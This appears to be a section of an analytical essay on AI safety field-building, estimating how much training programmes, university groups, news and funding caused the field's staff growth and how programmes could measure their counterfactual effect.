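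Cook and Corlouer's starting growth rate of 40% a year matches the rise from 400 to 1,100 people, but part of that rise came from McAleese's wider definition of non-technical work. Technical staff grew by 26% a year over the same period, closer to the 20% Cook and Corlouer expected after growth had slowed. Headcount is also only part of what they meant by capacity. The staff counts therefore make 40% plausible as a starting rate but don't confirm it, and they cover too few years to show whether growth is slowing towards 20%.

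The Center for AI Safety's 20% discount rate is harder to test, because any field growing by more than 20% a year could show such a head-start effect if its early researchers caused enough of the later growth. If they didn't, crowding alone has to justify the rate, which requires growth of about 38% a year. Technical staff have barely grown that fast on any estimate for the whole period since 2015. Total staff may have grown that fast, and conference papers have grown much faster.

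The remaining uncertainty about staff growth affects the engineer's decision only moderately. With a deadline ten years away, a recruit is worth about 30% less at 40% growth than at 21% if growth is independent of effort, and about 30% more if it depends on effort. Whether growth depends on effort matters more, making a difference of 8 research-years at 21% growth and 13.5 at 40%.

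## How much of the growth field-building caused

Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the field's recruiting, has twice asked people in the field why they joined, which headcounts can't show.

Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, ran the first survey in 2020, and Rose summarised it in *Introduction & Takeaways*. The survey covered people who did, or were interested in, work that the funder considered a priority for the long-term future. Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite, so the respondents were not a random sample. It asked them in several ways what had been important in their path to this work, and the questions produced different measures of each influence.

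The second survey, in 2023, had 329 respondents, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations and some promising early-career people. Each listed, without prompting, the four influences that had mattered most to their career. A programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding appeared on 60% of the lists. University groups came up most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), EA Global and its regional conferences (12%), and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing (11%).

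The team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do field-building themselves, so people who came through university groups were probably easier to find than people who had answered job adverts. Respondents also knew which funder was asking. The team warns about both problems and adds that the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. MATS got only six mentions and the online AI Safety Fundamentals course five, although such programmes now train far more people.

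Even a perfect sample would not show how much of the growth field-building caused, because an influence can be one of a person's four most important without being necessary for them to enter the field. Julian Hazell, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, credits a grant and a fellowship with making him useful much faster, but thinks he would probably have entered the field anyway. His colleague Catherine Brewer guesses that knowing people in Oxford who already thought about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner. In the worked calculation, with ten years left and growth independent of effort, a recruit who would never otherwise have entered is worth 5.5 research-years, while one who would have entered six months later is worth about 0.5.

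In the sample, 60% of people named a funded programme. If a quarter of them would otherwise have stayed out of the field, the programmes caused 15% of the careers. If three-quarters would have, the programmes caused 45%. The true share could even exceed 60%, since someone who listed only "a friend" may have a friend who became interested through a university group.

### Programmes that followed their alumni

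*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) checked what 17 training programmes publish about their results. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. None had compared its participants with people it turned away, so those that estimate how many participants would have entered the field anyway have had to use other methods.

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small project teams with a research mentor. For its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research looked up 101 people who had attended three online camps. It found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp and had since published something besides their camp project. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left 8, or about 8%. A survey gave a lower figure. Four of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal, which is 1.6% of all 249 participants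 if it changed nobody else's career. Arb Research settled on 5% to 10% of participants, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher.

This method credits the camp with anyone who had no research record and later acquired one, including people who signed up because they had already decided to change career. The camp's organisers also commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors had attended the camp. The assessment uses one of those directors as its example of a typical researcher the camp produced. Sam Holton, who did the investigation, had no such connection and had expected to find almost no real career changes.

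Arb estimated that funding an existing researcher for a year costs about $80,000. On its highest figure for the camp's budget, $300,000, the same money would have bought 3.75 research-years. Five to ten recruits from a camp of 100 people would then be 1.3 to 2.7 recruits for each research-year given up, well above the break-even rates of 0.07 to 0.40 in the worked calculation for deadlines of three and ten years. Even a conversion rate of 1.6% would just reach the top of that range. But this comparison ignores the time mentors and participants gave, and it treats a first publication as the start of a full research career.

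BlueDot Impact used application forms to make a similar estimate. Of the 342 people who got places on an alignment course in 2022, 18 were already working on AI safety, and 123 were by early 2024. Among the 105 newcomers, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to enter the field, and 20 had other plans or none. BlueDot believes that most of those 20 would not have entered without the course. If that is true of all 20, the course brought about 6% of its participants into the field, close to Arb's figure for the camp. Those 20 make up 16% of the alumni working in the field, compared with the 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed.

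Some of the other 85 might never have acted on their plans without the course. But ChatGPT came out between the applications and the follow-up, and could have drawn in some of the 20 by itself. BlueDot could have tested this by following up with the 108 people who applied to the same course and didn't get an offer. Their careers over the same two years would give some idea of how many applicants enter the field without it.

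MATS's contribution is harder to measure because it picks the strongest applicants it can find. When MATS asked fellows from the winter of 2023–24 what they would otherwise have done, 24% said alignment research without a mentor and 13% said alignment research with one. Fellows could give several answers, so between 24% and 37% expected to do such research anyway. Thomas-Walters points to another MATS survey, in which 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined may well have entered the field without MATS.

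In a 2024 analysis of its alumni, MATS reported that 10% of those who answered thought the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme mainly tries to help people enter safety careers sooner and doesn't claim to be the sole cause of their being hired. He also cited some larger effects, such as the safety organisation Apollo Research, whose founder, Marius Hobbhahn, says it wouldn't exist without MATS. One such case could be worth more than dozens of slightly earlier publications, but it would not be visible in an average over alumni.

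A newer survey, MATS (2026), collected answers from 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025, but its employment figures are of limited use. Its breakdown by cohort implies that about 95% of them work at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier AI companies, while its summary puts the share at safety organisations at "50–80%+". These figures can't all be right unless the categories overlap heavily. MATS also treats the results as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to reply. The answers about how MATS helped are more useful. Alumni most often mentioned greater skill (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Greater skill improves a person's research, whereas a CV or a reference may only affect who gets a job.

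Kairos (2026), which supports university groups and runs a research mentoring programme called SPAR, identified about 80 people who had gone on to full-time jobs at core safety organisations. It attributes a large fraction of these careers mainly to its own efforts, partly because many of the 80 had been through no other programme. Other programmes can't take credit for those people's careers, but some of them might have applied for safety jobs without any programme, for example after reading the news.

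Evaluations of single programmes can also understate the total effect of field-building. Suppose someone joins a university group, takes a course and then gets a fellowship. Losing any one of these would have given her a 16% chance of dropping out. If the chances are independent, losing all three would have given her a 41% chance.

### News, companies, governments and universities

The AI safety field grew faster after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences increased by 75% a year between 2019 and 2022 and by 149% a year over the next three years. But some of the growth began earlier. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a history based on a database of 323 events, puts the number of papers on mechanistic interpretability at about 34 in 2020 and 69 in 2021.

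FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same month ChatGPT was released. Its charitable arm had given AI safety an estimated $32 million between February and August of that year. If the field had depended heavily on that money, recruitment should have fallen in 2023, but the annual figures show no dip. This is weak evidence against the importance of funding, because other donors were still giving and interest generated by ChatGPT could have hidden a dip.

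Applications to SPAR are a clearer sign of outside interest in 2026. They rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and Kairos reports that many applicants mentioned recent events, such as Anthropic's powerful Claude Mythos model or an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the field's members brought in 21% more people a year, their recruiting alone could not have produced a 150% rise in half a year. However, applying is only the first step, and Kairos found that strong applications increased more slowly than the total.

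The effects of news and field-building may also depend on each other. Suppose 150 people enter the field in a year with both alarming news and good courses, but only 60 would have entered with the news alone and 50 with the courses alone. Without the courses, 90 fewer people would have entered, or 60% of the total, and without the news, 100 fewer, or 67%. Both figures correctly measure how much each one caused, even though they add up to more than 100%. The engineer needs the first figure, because she can decide whether to run a course but not whether there will be news.

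AI companies have recruited safety staff for their own reasons. In interviews that MATS conducted with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, people described two kinds of safety work at the leading companies, research and building safety methods into products. The companies fill the product jobs mostly with engineers they already employ. These engineers add to the field's headcount without any outside programme, although the researchers who work with them may have come through one.

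Governments have created jobs too. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* itemises $764 million in grants, of which about $309 million came from public programmes in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, mostly since 2023. Public bodies also account for 24% of the events it records for 2024 to 2026, up from none in the earliest period. The author warns that event counts partly reflect how thoroughly he searched, and that recent years were easier to search. It is also hard to say how much of the government funding field-building caused. 80,000 Hours cites the British and American AI institutes among the signs of field-building's progress, but a sceptic could argue that ChatGPT would have prompted governments to create them anyway.

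Many academics have also taken up the subject. About 85% of the increase in safety papers since 2019 has no visible link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder, but some of that work grew out of earlier safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began partly as safety research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, when it was standard practice in the industry. An academic who took up RLHF in 2024 relied on earlier researchers for the method, but probably chose it because of commercial demand. No training programme was needed, so this growth came from direct work.

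80,000 Hours doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active field-building, and this doubt is probably right for the growth in staff at safety organisations. The surveys and evaluations are consistent with field-building having caused anywhere from about 20% to 70% of the growth, depending on how many of the people who already wanted to enter the field would have managed it alone.

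In the worked calculation, a recruit would be worth 6.4 research-years over ten years if members of the field caused 20% of its growth, and 10 if they caused 70%. Over thirty years, the values would be 9.9 and 30, respectively. So for the next ten years, whether the engineer's recruit would have entered the field anyway matters more to her than how much of the growth its members caused.

Field-building can also cause growth that doesn't compound, a possibility the surveys don't cover. Suppose a funder pays seven people to run courses, and they bring in 100 researchers a year whether the field has 1,000 members or 5,000. The field-builders would deserve credit for all 100, but adding one more researcher to the field would not lead to any further recruits. Growth depends on the field's size only if members supply something that recruitment needs, such as referrals, teaching or supervision.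 MATS relies on volunteer mentors, so an extra senior researcher probably lets it train more people, but an extra beginner doesn't for at least some years.

### Whether the field can use more recruits

A recruit who takes a job that an equally good person would otherwise have filled adds nobody to the field. Thomas-Walters's second condition for counting a placement as growth excludes such placements, and none of the 17 programmes has published evidence on whether its placements meet that condition.

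MATS and SPAR get many more applicants than they accept. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports 1,184 completed applications for its sixth cohort and 2,210 for its tenth, in summer 2026. MATS made about 120 offers for the tenth cohort, or about one for every 18 applicants. SPAR expected to accept well over 500 of its 6,000 applicants, or more than one in 12.

Getting a job in the field after a fellowship is harder than these figures suggest. Kairos and Constellation expect research fellowships to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026. If the field had 1,100 staff in 2025 and grows by 21% to 40% a year, it adds between 230 and 440 posts, or one for every 4.5 to 11 new fellows. A broader count of 3,000 staff still gives about two to four fellows per new post. Departures open some more posts, and not every fellow wants one.

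Employers nevertheless say they can't find the people they need. In MATS's interviews, the scarcest were senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations hire people who already need little supervision, and promising beginners can't get the experience they need to be hired. AI is making this worse, because juniors often accept poorly designed AI-written code that experienced engineers would notice. Organisations expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years.

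The field is short of mentors, so if the engineer's course attracts another beginner, somebody else may have to wait for a mentor. A recruit who has already led a research team may instead let several beginners start work by mentoring them.

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* models a job market with a fixed number of jobs, where employers always choose the best applicants. In this model, the value of one more applicant depends on how much talent varies. The essay considers an exponential distribution, in which exceptional people are rare, and a heavy-tailed Fréchet distribution, in which a few people are far better than everyone else.

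Suppose there are 18 applicants for each job, as there are for each offer from MATS. If the amount of good applicants would do follows an exponential distribution, a successful applicant does on average 3.9 times as much good as the average applicant. But the person she displaces would have done 2.9 times as much, so only about a quarter of her work is a gain. With a heavy-tailed distribution whose shape parameter is 2, about half of her work is a gain. A recruit worth 5.5 research-years in the worked calculation would then be worth 1.4 in the exponential case and 2.8 in the heavy-tailed case. The essay also counts what unsuccessful applicants lose, such as the donations they would have made if they had kept their jobs. With these losses included, encouraging more people to apply eventually does more harm than good in the exponential case. Nobody has measured which distribution is closer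 to the truth.

But the number of jobs isn't really fixed. Hobbhahn used his time at MATS to develop a research agenda and find colleagues, and Apollo then hired other people. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records 24 organisations founded in 2024, the most in any year. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit pointed out that training programmes sometimes create the jobs their graduates fill, which a study of existing vacancies would miss. Another argued that programmes save employers much of the work of finding and assessing candidates, so they have some value even when they don't change who enters the field.

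Kairos and Constellation concluded from conversations with about 30 senior leaders that the field has a greater shortage of generalists, people who can run organisations, events and training programmes, than of researchers. An engineer who recruited one good operations manager might add more research than if she recruited another researcher, because a new organisation can't hire anyone until somebody runs its payroll.

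Kairos is a test of how fast field-building can expand. It had three staff in January 2026, has since grown to 12, and planned to reach 18 by the end of the year with $50 million from Coefficient Giving. It is starting an incubator, a database of candidates and several new kinds of workshop. One reader of its announcement warned that it was taking on too much and might become an organisation that nobody knew how to manage, and advised it to be ready to dismiss people if it grew too fast.

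Another reader worried, as some of Bergal's readers had, that recruits might speed up AI progress. Someone who runs a university group replied that Kairos selects applicants who care about the risks, teaches them to ask whether their work helps, and supports policy work. The reader didn't think this answered his concern. He wanted a serious programme to encourage people to leave jobs where they were making things worse, and doubted that the field had a good record of doing that.

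Ord warned in 2014 that rapid growth might change the field's aims, and they have changed as the field has grown. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events before 2014 to 6% in 2024 to 2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. Growth may have had little to do with this shift, because researchers in 2013 had no capable language models to study, and a field that had stayed small would probably also have turned to them once they existed.

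### Comparisons that would settle it

Most programmes already have the data for a better estimate. They score applicants, and people just below the admission cutoff are probably similar to people just above it. If the two groups' careers later differ, the programme is the likely cause. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design, and researchers have used it to study early-career grants and start-up accelerators.

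Suppose that eighteen months after admission decisions, 65% of applicants just above the programme's cutoff work full time on AI safety, as do 50% of those just below it. The programme could truthfully advertise a 65% placement rate, but it would have caused only 15 of every 65 of those careers, or 23%.

Having the usual 80% chance of detecting such a difference takes about 170 people in each group. A programme with 20 people per cohort close to each side of the line would need nine cohorts, so Thomas-Walters proposes pooling data from several programmes. The outcomes are mostly public, on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, and the programmes would not have to change how they select people. They would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their scores. They should also publish their definitions of success before anyone looks at the results.

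In its 2026 selection, MATS sent roughly the top 600 applicants by score to its mentors, who then made about 120 offers. Most people just above the 600th-place cutoff got only a chance to impress a mentor, so comparing their careers with those of people just below it would show little about the fellowship's effect. It would be better to compare the last people to get offers from each mentor with the first on that mentor's waiting list.

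Kidd objected to going further and admitting people by lottery, because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with, results take 6 to 18 months, and he thinks the field may have only a few years before AGI. These objections don't apply to a retrospective study, which would look up what happened to people MATS has already rejected. Thomas-Walters replied that the shortage of time makes that study more attractive.

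A commenter who has worked with ML4Good, which runs training camps, raised a different objection, that the camps exist mainly for the best three of about 15 participants. Those three may have more impact than the rest together, and they are never near the admissions cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied to a similar point that outstanding people are also the most likely to find their own way into the field. Either could be right, and comparing applicants near the cutoff can't show which. Such a comparison is better evidence on whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60 than on whether the programme should exist.

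Comparing accepted and rejected applicants also would not show how much of the field's growth field-building caused. There are more than 20 research fellowships, so someone rejected by one programme can often join another, and the comparison therefore understates the programmes' combined effect. It overstates the gain to the field if the accepted applicant takes a job that someone equally good would have filled. Employers could help correct this overstatement by recording, for each hire, whom they would have chosen otherwise and how much worse that person would have been.

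University groups could help measure a larger part of the effect. Kairos plans to start groups at more universities. If it listed forty suitable universities and randomly chose twenty to get groups first, students at all forty would see the same news about AI and could apply for the same jobs. Comparing how many graduates of each set later worked on safety would capture the effect of members recruiting their friends, whom alumni surveys usually miss. Following those friends for a few more years would show whether they recruited others in turn, as they would need to if growth depends on effort.

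The engineer could run her own small trial. If 80 people apply for her 40 places, she can admit the 25 she is sure about and fill the other 15 places by lottery from the next 30 applicants. With 15 people admitted by lottery and 15 turned away, she would learn almost nothing from one course. Thirty courses that did the same would have 450 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points.
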